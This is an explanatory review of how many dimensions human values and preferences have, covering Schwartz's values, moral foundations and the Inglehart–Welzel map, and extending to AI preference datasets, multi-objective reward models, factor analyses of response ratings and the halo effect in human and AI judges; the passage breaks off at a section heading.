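Moral foundations theory originally proposed five concerns behind moral judgment: care, fairness, loyalty, authority and purity. Graham and colleagues tested them in 2011 with a 30-item questionnaire, and a five-factor model fit the answers better than the simpler models they tried. The five concerns also fall into two broader categories, one that protects individuals (care and fairness) and one that binds groups together (loyalty, authority and purity).

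Other researchers have had trouble reproducing the five factors. When Iurino and Saucier tested a short version of the questionnaire in 27 countries, the five-factor model fitted poorly. There is also less cross-cultural evidence for moral foundations than for Schwartz's theory. A scoping review, *Understanding and assessing personality across cultures*, counted 34 articles that used Schwartz's values and ten that used moral foundations.

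Atari and colleagues (2023) replaced the questionnaire and found six foundations. They split fairness into equality (people should receive the same) and proportionality (people should receive what they earn). Someone can care strongly about one and reject the other, so a general question about fairness mixes two attitudes. As with Hofstede's later dimensions, the count rose because the researchers asked new questions.

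### Patterns between countries and between people

A pattern between countries need not hold between individuals. Suppose that differences between countries account for 20% of the variation in people's answers to each of five questions, and differences within countries account for the other 80%. Suppose also that country averages on any two questions correlate at 0.9, but answers within each country are uncorrelated. If we apply PCA to the country averages, the first component explains 92% of the variance. If we pool individuals from all countries, the correlation between two questions is only 0.2 × 0.9 = 0.18, and the first component explains 34%. Within a single country, each of the five components explains 20%.

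Schwartz's 19 personal values and Inglehart and Welzel's two country axes don't contradict each other, because they describe different parts of the variation in values. Schwartz and colleagues removed the differences between countries before they tested the 19 values, while Inglehart and Welzel averaged people's answers within each country, which removed the differences between individuals.

The ecological fallacy is the mistake of assuming that a pattern between groups also holds between people. Haller (2002), in *Theory and Method*, lists the level of analysis among the weaknesses of Inglehart's work, along with poorly defined concepts and scales. Inglehart and Welzel reply that the fallacy lies in moving from one level to the other without checking, and that an average attitude is as legitimate a national statistic as average income. Their reply supports using the map to describe countries,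 but not the broader statement in the World Values Survey's *WVS Cultural Map* (2023) that "human belief systems boil down to these two major dimensions", because people's beliefs may vary in ways that country averages hide.

### Short questionnaires and generous raters

A questionnaire can't separate two values if it has too few questions about them. The European Social Survey measures Schwartz's ten values with 21 items. *Bringing Values Back In* (Davidov, Schmidt and Schwartz, 2008) tested it in 20 countries and could distinguish only seven values, having merged some neighbouring ones. *Operationalizing the Theory of Human Values* (Saris, Knoppen and Schwartz) also notes that factor analysis separated the ten poorly. A broad value such as universalism covers tolerance, justice and nature, and two or three items can't cover all of these and also correlate strongly with one another. Schwartz's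 19 narrower values partly solve this problem but require a longer questionnaire.

Rival theories of human values start from different lists. *An Empirical Comparison of Human Value Models* compares Schwartz's 19 values with a "functional theory" whose questionnaire has 18 items in six groups. A count based on either questionnaire will miss any value left out of it. Schwartz tried to reduce this risk by inviting collaborators in each country to add values they thought were missing.

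Some people give high ratings to everything, which makes all the ratings correlate and can look like a dimension of values. Schwartz often corrects for this by subtracting each person's average rating from all of that person's ratings. Someone who rates tradition 6 and novelty 4 then has the same scores, +1 and −1, as someone who rates them 4 and 2. Strack and Dobewall instead estimated the tendency to agree as a separate component, alongside two axes of values, using European Social Survey data from 33 countries.

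Subtracting each person's average makes their scores add up to zero, so a higher score on one value requires lower scores on others. If four broad values were unrelated and equally variable, this correction alone would make each pair correlate at −0.33. With 19 values, the figure would be only −0.06. Some of the apparent conflict between broad values can therefore come from the correction. It does not explain the circle, however, because Schwartz and colleagues drew their 2012 map from uncorrected ratings.

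### Do the questions mean the same in every country?

Comparing values across countries requires questions that work the same way in each country, a property called measurement equivalence or invariance. Researchers test for it at three levels. Configural invariance means the same questions measure the same values in every country. Metric invariance means a given increase in how strongly people hold a value raises their answers by the same amount in each country. Scalar invariance adds that people who hold a value equally strongly give the same answers on average, wherever they live.

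Suppose one language has a weaker word for "important", so its speakers answer half a point higher than other people with the same values. The correlations within each country stay the same, and metric invariance holds. But translation alone makes the country averages differ by half a point, so scalar invariance fails.

The Schwartz questionnaires show this pattern. In the study of 49 groups, Schwartz and Cieciuch found metric invariance for three of the four broad values. The fourth, which combines power and achievement, met the standard only approximately, even after adjustments. Scalar invariance failed for all four. For self-transcendence, requiring it lowered a fit index, on which 1 is perfect, from 0.947 to 0.877, while the usual test allows a drop of only 0.01. The shorter European scale fails in the same way, and *Comparing results of an exact vs. an approximate (Bayesian) measurement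 invariance test* warns that comparing country averages on it may therefore be meaningless.

Schwartz and Cieciuch had not expected scalar invariance from such a complex model in so many groups, and they advise against comparing the groups' averages. In their view, metric invariance is enough to compare which values people in each country put first and how values relate to other attitudes. The lack of scalar invariance therefore matters little for the circle, which depends on correlations within countries.

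This problem is more serious for the Inglehart–Welzel map, which consists entirely of country averages. Alemán and Woods tested its two axes in 2016 and concluded that they are not comparable across most of the countries surveyed. Welzel and Inglehart disputed the requirement that the parts of an index correlate in the same way inside every country. They argued that an index can combine separate parts of a culture, much as an index of development combines income and schooling. In their view, the map should be judged by whether the country scores predict what the theory says they should, such as democracy.

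*Changing Mass Priorities* had already argued that attitudes linked to modernization are easier to compare across countries than most. Its example was a question about religious attendance, for which country figures from the World Values Survey and the European Social Survey correlated at 0.97. This is good evidence that the surveys measure reliably, but weaker evidence that the question means the same thing in every country, because a misleading translation could shift the answers in both surveys by the same amount. Attendance is also a behaviour, which is easier to ask about than a value. The links with democracy and wealth are stronger support for the map. They justify using the country scores as predictors, but don't show that each question has the same meaning everywhere.

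### Broad axes and finer values

The traditions find different numbers of dimensions, but they all describe values at more than one level of detail. Moral foundations divide into two groups, Minkov treats power distance as part of individualism, and the nine factors from 109 countries can be reduced to three. *A Hierarchical Structure of Basic Human Values* (Cieciuch, Davidov and colleagues, 2014) tested Schwartz's values as a hierarchy, with narrow values inside broader ones. *The Theory of Individual Values in the Chinese Population* (Wang, Zhu and colleagues, 2025) found both the 19 narrow values and the four broad ones in the same answers from 9,590 people in China.

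The broad axes leave out much of how people differ. If two numbers per person determined everyone's scores on all 19 values, we could draw each value as a direction on a flat surface, with the two axes scaled so that people vary equally and independently along them. The correlation between two values would then be the cosine of the angle between them. With 19 directions in 360 degrees, at least one pair would be no more than 19 degrees apart, so those two values would correlate at about 0.95 or more. Schwartz and colleagues estimated all 171 correlations between the 19 values, allowing for measurement error, and none exceeded 0.80. So people differ along more than two dimensions even within this one questionnaire, though the argument doesn't show how many more.

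Country averages leave out even more, because they hide the differences between people in the same country. Inglehart and Welzel emphasise how far apart countries are, noting that most nationalities are at least one or two standard deviations from the Italians on their map. But if two countries' averages on one axis are one standard deviation apart, and scores in each country follow a bell curve of the same width, a random person from the lower-scoring country has a 24% chance of scoring above a random person from the other. At two standard deviations, the chance is 8%.

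## Do the axes of value surveys show up in the responses people prefer?

Value surveys ask about God, obedience and national pride, but people often ask chatbots for travel tips or a headline for a blog post. Someone with traditional values may not want a traditional answer to these requests. *Cultivating Pluralism In Algorithmic Monoculture* (Zhang, Milli and colleagues, 2026) tested whether the two Inglehart–Welzel axes matter for everyday requests.

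### Choosing between responses with different values

The researchers began with an exploratory study of about 200 people in each of five countries, the United States, France, Italy, Brazil and India. Participants compared responses that varied along one of four axes, and could describe a better response if none suited them. Two of the axes were the Inglehart–Welzel axes, and the other two were individualism against collectivism and traditional against progressive gender roles. Preferences varied most along the Inglehart–Welzel axes, so the researchers used these for 70% of the prompts in the main survey.

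For that survey, the polling company YouGov recruited 3,000 people in each country, or 15,000 in total. Each person saw 20 of 60 prompts, such as "Who were the Normans?" and a request for a funny toast at an ex's wedding. Meta's Llama-3.3-70B-Instruct model wrote four short responses to each prompt. Two represented opposite ends of a value axis, one was balanced, and one was a default response, written without any instruction about values.

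A secular-rational choice scored 1, a balanced choice 0.5 and a traditional choice 0. The other axis used the same scale, from survival (0) to self-expression (1). A person's position on each axis was their average score, so someone who picked two secular-rational responses, one balanced and one traditional would score 2.5 / 4 = 0.625. The main analysis left out choices of the default response, which usually leaned secular-rational or toward self-expression. Including it would have given people two options at that end of the axis.

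In all five countries, scores centred on the middle of both axes but spread widely, with many people in each quadrant. Inglehart and Welzel derived these axes from differences between country averages, but the axes did not separate the countries on everyday prompts. Zhang and colleagues suggest that the prompts were too far from politics for national differences to appear.

Some of the spread within countries could be noise. On average, 14 of a person's 20 prompts concerned the two axes, and Americans chose the default response 61% of the time. If that rate applies to these prompts, it leaves only five or six scored choices per American, or about three per axis. If people picked at random among the other three responses, 74% of them would still score above or below the middle of an axis after three choices, and the standard deviation of their scores would be 0.24. To show that people differ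 consistently, researchers would need to check whether a person's choices on some prompts predict their choices on others.

### How closely do models match people?

Zhang and colleagues also had 21 models answer the same prompts, 20 times each. GPT-4o compared every answer with the balanced response and scored it on the same scale. They tested GPT-4o's judgments on the survey's labelled responses, and it was right 80–91% of the time.

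Almost all the models' scores in English were on the secular-rational and self-expression side. Scores in French, Italian and Portuguese were mostly on that side too, but some models gave more traditional and survival-oriented answers in Hindi. One Llama model, when asked to introduce an essay on the importance of Wikipedia, emphasised civic engagement and inclusivity in English, but free access and saving time in Hindi.

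The researchers counted a person as matched by the models' English answers if that person scored at least as high as the lowest model score on each of the two axes, and 41% of people did. This figure measures how many people fall in the same region of the map as the models, not how often a model gives the answer a person would choose.

The models do better by that second measure. People chose the default response 61% of the time in the United States, 53% in Italy, 51% in France, 45% in Brazil and 35% in India, compared with the 25% expected if all four responses were equally popular. They may have liked it for reasons unrelated to values, since it was the only response the model wrote without trying to express a particular outlook. Including these choices moved people's scores toward self-expression, but many people in every country still scored on the survival side.

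### What the candidate responses leave out

Developers usually create candidate responses by temperature sampling, which means running a model several times with some randomness in its choice of words. Zhang and colleagues checked how often a set of four such responses covered each end of the two axes. Averaged across models, only 15% of sets included a traditional response and 30% a survival-oriented one. More randomness did not reliably improve coverage, because different wording can express the same values. When a user wrote "I'm procrastinating, can we chat?", all four of GPT-4o's answers opened with "Of course!" and asked what was on the user's mind.

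The researchers then asked a model to write four responses at once "that represent diverse values". They call this negatively correlated sampling, because including one kind of response makes another of the same kind less likely. For the procrastination prompt, one new response suggested working for just five minutes, and another defended slowing down to enjoy a conversation. Coverage rose to 60% for traditional responses and 53% for survival-oriented ones, although the researchers hadn't specifically asked for either kind.

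To test whether this affects training, Zhang and colleagues paired PRISM's opening prompts with three sets of candidate responses. One set came from temperature sampling with a single Llama model, another was PRISM's original responses from 21 models, and the third came from asking one Llama model for responses that reflect diverse values. An automated judge replaced the human raters and always chose the response closest to one value, such as tradition. The researchers then trained models on these choices and had the judge compare the trained models' answers with those of the original models. A win rate of 50% means training had no overall effect.

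The table shows the results for a small Llama model and direct preference optimization (DPO), a common method that trains a chatbot on preference pairs without a separate reward model.

| Value the judge favoured | One model, temperature sampling | 21 models, temperature sampling | One model, diverse values |
|---|---|---|---|
| Traditional | 49% | 56% | 81% |
| Survival | 51% | 62% | 81% |
| Secular-rational | 53% | 53% | 70% |
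| Self-expression | 68% | 63% | 96% |

Across four training methods, two model sizes and four values, the diverse candidates gave the best result in 31 of 32 comparisons. The exception was a small model that was given ten examples of survival-oriented choices in its prompt instead of being retrained. Gains were smallest for secular-rational values, probably because the original models already expressed them. Models also learned from ordinary candidates, but usually much less than from diverse ones. These experiments show what a model can learn from a perfectly consistent judge, but real people's choices are noisier.

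In the Bradley–Terry model, a person's weight on a quality, w_k, affects a choice only through its product with d_k, the difference between the two responses in that quality. If d_k is zero, the weight has no effect, so a dataset can't reveal an axis along which its candidate responses don't differ, however many people judge them. Small differences make the weight hard to estimate, because the statistical information that one choice provides about w_k is p(1 − p)·d_k², where p is the probability of choosing the first response. For choices near 50–50, halving the difference means a researcher needs about four times as many pairs to estimate the weight equally well.

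Standard training data has the same weakness. *Value Drifts* (Bhatia, Nayak et al., 2025) found that preferred and rejected responses took nearly the same mix of positions on topics such as immigration and abortion. Training with DPO on one widely used dataset changed how often a model supported, opposed or stayed neutral on three such topics by at most 13 percentage points, but a different training method produced a shift of 27 points on climate change. Preference training could reshape a model's positions when it used pairs built to contrast clearly in values.

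### The Community Alignment dataset

Zhang and colleagues used their sampling method to collect Community Alignment, a dataset of 233,319 comparisons by 3,603 people in the same five countries. In the first turn of a conversation, each person chose among four responses, one default and three written to represent diverse values. In later turns, all four were written to be diverse.

The dataset is better suited than PRISM to studying how people differ. The median participant completed 26 conversations, compared with six in PRISM, and at least ten people judged the same responses to each of 2,582 prompts. About two-thirds of the comparisons are in languages other than English. However, participants had to know some English, and the researchers could not balance the sample by education.

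Responses can still be alike in ways that matter when the model is asked for diverse values. *From Preference Data to Personalization* (2026) found that in 67.8% of the compared pairs in the English part of Community Alignment, the two responses did not differ in how far they agreed with the user's claims. These pairs therefore reveal little about which users like a chatbot to agree with them.

Liu, Bhatia and colleagues (2026), in *Predicting Alignment Generalization with Value Representations*, searched six public datasets, including Community Alignment, for pairs in which one response clearly expressed a value more than the other. They wanted 4,000 pairs for each of 66 values taken from the constitution that Anthropic uses to train its Claude models, but had to drop 17 values because the datasets contained too few suitable pairs. Using each pair for only one value made the target harder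 to reach, but even large preference datasets evidently contain few clear examples of some values.

### Two axes by design

Zhang and colleagues' survey gives some evidence that the Inglehart–Welzel axes matter for AI responses, but not that there are only two, because the researchers chose the axes and then wrote responses that differed along them. If they had varied humour instead, people's humour scores would have varied too.

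The exploratory study partly checked for other values, because participants could suggest responses that expressed them. But with about 1,000 people and 14 prompts each, it could easily have missed some. Zhang and colleagues agree that the two axes do not cover all human preferences. They argue that a dataset should at least reveal two of the broadest known differences in values, and that ordinary candidate responses do not reveal them. This argument does not depend on how many axes people differ along.

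The preferences on these prompts could also have fewer than two dimensions. If the people who prefer secular-rational responses are mostly the same people who prefer self-expression, one axis would describe both preferences. Someone who wants a traditional wedding toast may also not care about tradition in a travel recommendation, and an average score would then combine unrelated preferences.

### Schwartz values as coordinates

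Other researchers describe AI responses with Schwartz's values, the most widely used value framework for language models according to the review *Large Language Model Psychometrics* (2025). In an early example, *Value FULCRA* (2023), Yao and colleagues treat each response as a point in a ten-dimensional space, with one coordinate for each of Schwartz's ten basic values. A developer picks a target point, and training moves the model's responses closer to it.

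*Do LLMs Have Values?* (2026) scored 106 models on each of Schwartz's ten values, using questions from the World Values Survey, the source of the two Inglehart–Welzel axes. Annotators marked which values each question counted for or against, and the models then answered the questions. The ten dimensions therefore come from Schwartz's theory, not from people's choices between responses.

A model's position also depends on how researchers measure it. *Large Language Model Psychometrics* reports that the values models express on questionnaires often differ from those in their open-ended answers. *From Value Conditioning to Behavioral Shift* (2025) therefore trained models on survey ratings and tested them on both new survey questions and behavioural tasks.

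Poole and Jahanbakhsh (2026), in *Personalized Alignment of Language Models with Human Value Profiles*, used Schwartz's 19 narrower values to adapt advice to individuals. They had questionnaire answers from 959 Americans and selected 152 profiles that differed as much as possible. For each request, a language model rated the relevance of every value as 0, 0.5 or 1. The system then multiplied this rating by the value's importance to the user, relative to the user's own average:

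s_v = u_v · r_v

It multiplied the user's score on each value by that value's relevance to the question, then steered the response toward the two values with the highest products. Suppose a user scores 1.2 on self-direction and 0.8 on security. If a question about changing jobs is fully relevant to security but only half relevant to self-direction, the products are 0.8 for security and 0.6 for self-direction, so security ranks first.

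Poole and Jahanbakhsh measured success by the rank correlation between a user's priorities and the values an automated rater found in the response. The correlation was 0.13 without personalization and 0.29 when the prompt described all 19 of the user's values. A prompt built around the selected values raised it to 0.37, and combining that prompt with additional training raised it to 0.52. So although 19 numbers may describe a person's values, only a few of them help with any one request.

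This doesn't show that two values per request are enough. Poole and Jahanbakhsh limited each request to two values partly for technical reasons, and they built each test scenario around a conflict between two values. Human readers also noticed less change than the automated scores might suggest. On a six-point scale, they rated the selected values only 0.19 points higher in responses personalized by prompting than in ordinary ones.

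Values are also irrelevant to many requests. In a sample of real chatbot conversations, Poole and Jahanbakhsh found a conflict between values in 25% of requests for personal advice.

### Do survey answers predict a person's choices?

To test this directly, researchers would give people a value survey, have them choose between AI responses, and check whether the survey answers improve predictions of their choices. Zhang and colleagues calculated people's positions from their choices, so they did not run this test. Poole and Jahanbakhsh had survey answers but aimed to express a user's values, not to predict which response the user would prefer.

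The closest evidence comes from PRISM, whose participants rated the importance of qualities such as factuality, creativity and safety before they talked to any model. Kirk and colleagues found that these ratings correlated only weakly with the reasons participants later gave for their choices. *Abstract Priorities, Concrete Rewards* (Chen, Zheng and Zhu, 2026) then tested whether the ratings predict which responses people prefer.

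Whether people preferred responses with the qualities they said they valued depended on how Chen and colleagues measured those qualities. They first used properties of the text, such as the density of numbers and names as a sign of factual content. On average, people who said a quality was important did not detectably favour responses that scored higher on these measures. Chen and colleagues then used other participants' impressions of the model that wrote each response. People who valued creativity, for example, tended to give higher ratings to models that others found creative. Stated priorities therefore give some information about preferences, but the link can go undetected when the responses are measured poorly.

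The information in people's stated priorities was too weak to improve predictions of their individual choices. A model that ignored who was choosing correctly ordered 65.8% of held-out pairs. Chen and colleagues added the priorities in four ways, and accuracy changed by between −0.23 and +0.02 percentage points. One version slightly improved predictions of the ratings themselves, but not of which response a person rated higher. A better model of the average person, with no personal information, raised accuracy by 1.11 points.

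These questions were about AI systems, so the result may not apply to broader values. PRISM participants also described their core beliefs in their own words, and Chen and colleagues measured how similar each response was to that description. When people compared two responses from the same model, this similarity had almost no relation to their ratings. But the measure may mostly detect shared subject matter. For example, a response that criticises religion can score as similar to a believer's self-description because both discuss faith.

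More specific statements were more useful. People who had asked for shorter answers in earlier conversations gave less weight to length in later ones. Adding such feedback to the prediction model raised accuracy by 0.13 points, the only statistically significant gain from personal information. Chen and colleagues suggest asking people directly about concrete properties such as length. The same approach might work for values. In an example from Zhang and colleagues, some users struggling with a loss would want spiritual comfort and others a secular reply. Asking people which they want may predict their choice better than asking how important God is in their life.

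## How many separate qualities do ratings of AI responses measure?

Some developers ask raters to score responses on concrete properties, such as correctness or verbosity, rather than asking users what they want. They use these scores to train a multi-objective reward model, which predicts a separate score for each property and then combines the scores into one. Adding more properties doesn't guarantee more dimensions, because raters may give nearly the same scores for two of them.

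### Building a multi-objective reward model

Developers first choose which qualities to measure, then collect ratings. In *HelpSteer*, Wang, Dong and colleagues (2023) chose five for a public dataset from the chip company NVIDIA: overall helpfulness, correctness (all the relevant facts and no errors), coherence (clear and consistent expression), complexity (how much expertise the content requires) and verbosity (the amount of detail). A language model wrote four responses to each of about 10,000 prompts, and some 200 American annotators scored each response from 0 to 4 on every quality. They scored responses individually rather than comparing them in pairs, because the number of possible pairs grows with the square of the number of responses. After quality checks, 37,120 rated responses remained.

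A language model turns a prompt and a response into a long list of numbers. For each quality, Wang and colleagues added a small output layer that predicts the rating from that list. Their model had nine outputs because they also used four labels from an older dataset: quality, humour, creativity and toxicity.

Human ratings are slow to collect, so *UltraFeedback* (2023) used GPT-4 as the rater. GPT-4 scored four responses at a time from 1 to 5 on qualities such as instruction following, where 1 means the answer is irrelevant and 5 means it meets every requirement. Wang and colleagues were reluctant to trust such ratings, especially those nobody had checked against human judgment.

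Finally, the model combines its K scores, usually as a weighted sum:

r(x, y) = g_1·s_1(x, y) + … + g_K·s_K(x, y)

With fixed weights, each quality counts the same amount on every prompt, although humour that improves a story can spoil a business letter. *Interpretable Preferences via Multi-Objective Reward Modeling and Mixture-of-Experts* (2024) introduced ArmoRM, a model whose weights depend on the prompt. ArmoRM gives each response 19 scores, including ones for honesty, verbosity and safety. A second network, the gating network, takes the prompt as input and produces 19 weights that add up to 1. A debiasing step then adjusts the result.

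Suppose response A scores 4 for correctness and 2 for style, while response B scores 3 and 4. If ArmoRM's gating network assigns weights of 0.9 and 0.1 to a tax question, A wins by 3.8 to 3.1. If it assigns 0.4 and 0.6 to a request for a poem, B wins by 3.6 to 2.8. These weights depend on the prompt, whereas the weights in a personal reward depend on the user, so ArmoRM gives a response the same score for every user. Because the weights change with the prompt, no single direction describes what ArmoRM rewards, according to *reward-lens* (2026), a software library for examining reward models.

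Later models still differ in how many qualities they use. *Bradley-Terry and Multi-Objective Reward Modeling Are Complementary* (2025) trains a network on preference pairs and attribute ratings together. The ratings come from *HelpSteer2* (2024), which kept HelpSteer's five qualities. The model matched ArmoRM on a standard benchmark with about one-sixteenth of the training data. ArmoRM's longer list of qualities gave it no visible advantage there, although the two models' training methods also differ.

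*Debiasing Online Preference Learning via Preference Feature Preservation* (Kim, Yoon and colleagues, 2025) used 25 features, five each for style, tone, harmlessness, background knowledge and informativeness. For each preference pair, GPT-4o inferred which feature in each group had mattered, so every choice received exactly five explanations. *UniARM* (2026) accepts any number of dimensions with a weight for each, which also lets a user steer the output.

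Other papers reuse ArmoRM's list of 19 objectives. *Online Distributionally Robust LLM Alignment via Regression to Relative Reward* (2025) trained chatbots on two of the objectives at a time and tested them on five, including three not used in training. Improvement on an untrained objective is less impressive if that objective largely overlaps with a trained one.

### Do different names mean different qualities?

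The two HelpSteer datasets give the correlation of each quality with overall helpfulness:

| Quality | HelpSteer | HelpSteer2 |
|---|---|---|
| Correctness | 0.85 | 0.94 |
| Coherence | 0.63 | 0.50 |
| Complexity | 0.24 | 0.18 |
| Verbosity | 0.26 | 0.06 |

In HelpSteer, the four qualities together explain 73.0% of the variance in helpfulness. Correctness alone explains 72.7%, the square of its unrounded correlation with helpfulness (0.8525). The other three add only about 0.3 percentage points, even though coherence would explain 40% by itself. Correctness therefore predicts nearly everything about helpfulness that coherence does, which requires the two to correlate at between 0.70 and 0.79. Wang and colleagues found that each quality made a statistically significant contribution, but with 37,000 responses even a tiny contribution can be significant.

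Responses in HelpSteer2 differ in verbosity, but verbosity has almost no correlation with the average helpfulness rating, so the ratings must have at least two dimensions. Whether complexity and verbosity add one further dimension or two depends on how strongly they correlate with each other.

The correlations depend on which responses people rate. Stronger models wrote the responses in HelpSteer2, and most of these were coherent. Because coherence varied less, its correlation with helpfulness fell from 0.63 to 0.50, though raters may have cared about coherence just as much as before.

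When ratings are correlated, they measure fewer dimensions. For example, suppose raters score responses on three qualities, and every pair of qualities correlates at 0.7. The first eigenvalue of the correlation matrix is 1 + 2 × 0.7 = 2.4, and the other two are 1 − 0.7 = 0.3 each. Only the first exceeds 1, so Kaiser's rule counts one dimension. The eigenvalues add up to 3, so the first component carries 2.4 / 3 = 80% of the variance. HelpSteer's ratings of helpfulness, correctness and coherence are similar, with about 83% of their variance in one component.

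Adding more qualities of the same kind does not change the number of separate qualities measured. If 19 qualities all correlated at 0.7, the first eigenvalue would be 1 + 18 × 0.7 = 13.6, or 72% of the variance, and the other 18 eigenvalues would still be 0.3 each. The 11 concepts that Eldagla and colleagues measured inside a reward model overlapped similarly.

The weaker components can still matter. If two responses are equally good overall, but one is more accurate and the other is clearer, the first component can't distinguish them. But random error can make two qualities look more distinct than they are. Suppose that for each of two qualities, two independent sets of ratings correlate at 0.8. If the errors in different ratings are unrelated, an observed correlation of 0.7 between their ratings implies a correlation of 0.7 / 0.8 = 0.875 between the qualities themselves.

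A list of qualities can also miss what determines the overall verdict. *Towards Provably Unbiased LLM Judges via Bias-Bounded Evaluation* (2026) reports that AI judges' scores on individual criteria explained 74% of the variance in overall verdicts for GPT-4o-mini but only 10% for DeepSeek-R1-32B, even with a formula that allowed for curved relationships and interactions between criteria. The unexplained part could come from qualities missing from the list or from inconsistent judging.

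### Qualities that move together in the text

Some qualities correlate before anyone rates them. *Uncovering Factor Level Preferences to Improve Human-Model Alignment* (Oh, Kim and colleagues, 2024) introduces PROFILE, a method that measures qualities from the text itself. The researchers asked language models to write five versions of a response, meant to earn scores from 1 to 5. A program counted the words in each version, and GPT-4o split each version into separate facts and judged which ones gave helpful additional information.

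Oh and colleagues describe correlations for three models. When these models answered questions from an academic forum, the length, number of facts and helpfulness of their answers correlated strongly. The researchers find this unsurprising, because a longer answer has room for more facts and more facts often help. But PROFILE defines helpfulness as the share of facts that are helpful, so padding an answer doesn't automatically raise it.

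The correlation also reflects how models write when asked for a better response. For each quality, Oh and colleagues took the share of pairs in which the higher-scored response had more of it and subtracted the share in which it had less. For GPT-4o's answers, the difference was 0.96 for length, 0.90 for helpfulness and 0.86 for number of facts. For people's preferences on the same forum, it was 0.15, 0.19 and 0.16.

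A response can also be much longer without containing many more facts. In a summarisation task, GPT-4o wrote two summaries of a dispute over a gas bill, one meant to earn a score of 5 and the other a 3. The first had 93 words and ten facts, the second had 61 words and nine facts, and people preferred the second. A dataset with many such pairs would show more dimensions than one in which every better answer is also longer.

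### How many factors do the ratings contain?

Factor analyses of human ratings tend to find about four factors, even when the questionnaire has many more scales. For *Unpacking Human Preference for LLMs*, Petrova, Gordon and Blindow (2026) had 514 Americans complete six everyday tasks, such as planning a week's meals, each with a different model. Participants rated their experience on 30 scales, and four eigenvalues were above 1. The researchers had expected five factors, but their test put the correlation between "task effectiveness" and "reasoning" at 1.006. A correlation can't exceed 1, so this result meant the ratings did not distinguish the two.

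They settled on four groups: task performance and reasoning, communication style, fluidity of the interaction, and trust and safety. The eight ratings in the first group had a reliability (Cronbach's alpha) of 0.969, which implies an average correlation of about 0.8 between them. *Assessing Quality of Experience in Natural Language Generation of German Text* (2026) also found four factors when crowdworkers rated machine-translated and automatically simplified text on scales between opposite adjectives.

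Ratings by AI judges can be similarly concentrated. *Style Outweighs Substance* (2024) analysed 12,000 GPT-4o judgments on five criteria and extracted three factors that explained 64% of the variance. Correctness, completeness and style all had loadings above 0.8 on the first factor, which explained 41%. The other two explained 12% and 11%, each less than the 20% of total variance that a single criterion contributes. Together, the three factors explained only 4% of the variance in safety.

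*DeanLLM* (Qian, Cheng and colleagues, 2026) compared human and AI ratings of feedback that AI tutors wrote on computer science assignments. Three researchers rated 200 pieces of feedback on 16 dimensions, including clarity, tone, advice on next steps and three types of factual error. A version of GPT-4.1 trained on human ratings then rated 2,000 pieces on the same dimensions.

Kaiser's rule gave four factors for the human ratings and six for the AI ratings. The scree plots flattened after the fifth factor in both, and Qian and colleagues kept five to compare the two. Four factors merged distinct traits, and six fragmented the AI ratings. In both sets of ratings, two types of factual error were correlated, as were an encouraging tone and praise for the work's strengths. But the human ratings were more strongly correlated with each other overall, and most pairs of AI ratings had correlations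 near zero.

Qian and colleagues interpret this as people judging feedback as a whole while the AI reviewer applied each criterion separately. Sample size doesn't explain the difference in counts, since Kaiser's rule tends to overcount in small samples and the human sample was the smaller one. There are other possible explanations, however:

- The human and AI ratings covered different sets of feedback, by partly different tutors.
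- The researchers divided most of the 200 pieces among themselves. If one of them was more lenient on every dimension, this alone would make the dimensions correlate.
- The AI reviewer gave each tutor an average of between 91 and 99 out of 100 for content quality, which left little variation to correlate.
- On content quality, its agreement with the human ratings was only 0.32 on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. Some of its apparent independence between dimensions may therefore be error.

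### The halo effect

The halo effect is the tendency for an overall impression to influence every specific rating. A reader who likes an answer's confident tone may also rate it as more accurate and complete. *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (2026) cites evidence of this in human ratings going back to Thorndike in 1920, and has AI judges score one criterion at a time to avoid it.

But good responses may really be good in several ways. A stronger model makes fewer errors and writes more clearly, and a wrong answer is rarely helpful. Definitions also overlap. In HelpSteer, a correct response must include all the relevant facts, which is also part of being helpful. *LLM Judges as Raters* (Sunkavalli, 2026), a study of how AI models grade student essays, therefore defines halo as only the correlation that remains after accounting for real differences in ability. Raw correlations between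 a judge's scores on different criteria ranged from 0.48 to 0.79, but Sunkavalli attributes most of that correlation to students who write well in several respects.

One way to distinguish the two explanations is to have different people rate different qualities. One person's overall impression can't create a correlation between their rating of correctness and someone else's rating of coherence. Suppose that when the same person rates both qualities, the ratings correlate at 0.70. The table gives two hypothetical results from a study with separate raters.

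| Correlation | Mostly halo | Mostly real |
|---|---|---|
| Same person, two qualities | 0.70 | 0.70 |
| Two people, same quality | 0.60 | 0.60 |
| Two people, different qualities | 0.15 | 0.54 |
| Implied correlation between the qualities | 0.25 | 0.90 |

The last row divides the third row by the second to correct for two people not fully agreeing even when they rate the same quality. Factor analysis of one person's ratings would give the same answer in both cases, although the qualities are nearly independent in the first case and nearly identical in the second. Using separate raters doesn't completely solve the problem, because the same confident tone may mislead both.

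Experiments can test for such shared impressions by changing one feature and keeping the rest constant. If researchers insert a factual error into a well-written response, correctness ratings should fall. If style ratings fall too, that drop is a halo effect, because the style hasn't changed. *Variance-Aware LLM Annotation for Strategy Research* (2026) ran a similar test on AI-generated ratings of business models by adding a sentence that named a backer. Naming a famous investor or entrepreneur shifted the ratings by 12 to 13 percentage points, although the business model was the same.

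Human raters are also susceptible to the halo effect. *Human Feedback is not Gold Standard* (2023) varied how assertive AI responses were and found that assertiveness distorted people's judgments of errors. This shows that a rating labelled "accuracy" can partly measure tone, but not how much of the correlation in ordinary ratings comes from the halo effect.

Changing the rating procedure gives a rough estimate of how large the halo effect is for AI judges. Sunkavalli had six AI judges score the same essays both on all criteria at once and with a separate request for each criterion. Separate requests cut the median leftover correlation from 0.31 to 0.16. Because the essays were the same, the reduction must come from the procedure. But estimates of halo also depend on the statistical model. The same human raters had values of 0.00 to 0.26 in one analysis and 0.36 to 0.59 in another.

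People do separate some qualities from their overall impression, so halo can't fully explain their ratings. In Petrova and colleagues' main study, 23,404 participants compared pairs of models on each of the four groups of qualities and then overall. They declared a tie on trust and safety in 65% of comparisons, but an overall tie in only 10%. So in at least 55% of comparisons, people chose an overall winner but rated the two models equal on trust and safety.

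*JudgeProfile* (2026), which examines AI judges on 87 attributes, includes an even clearer case. Seven people compared two responses, and all agreed that the first was more cautious and the second more direct, but they split two to five on which was better. If a halo effect had made their attribute ratings follow their overall preferences, those ratings would have split too. Here the ratings measure how the responses differ, and the disagreement comes from how much each person values caution and directness.

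## Which features of a response explain most choices?

A rating form covers only the qualities its designers put on it. Researchers can instead infer the features from people's choices alone. Some have a language model guess why each person chose a response, while others look for patterns in the text. Their results range from 21 categories of reasons to 4,096 directions, partly because the researchers count different things.

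### Reasons inferred by a language model

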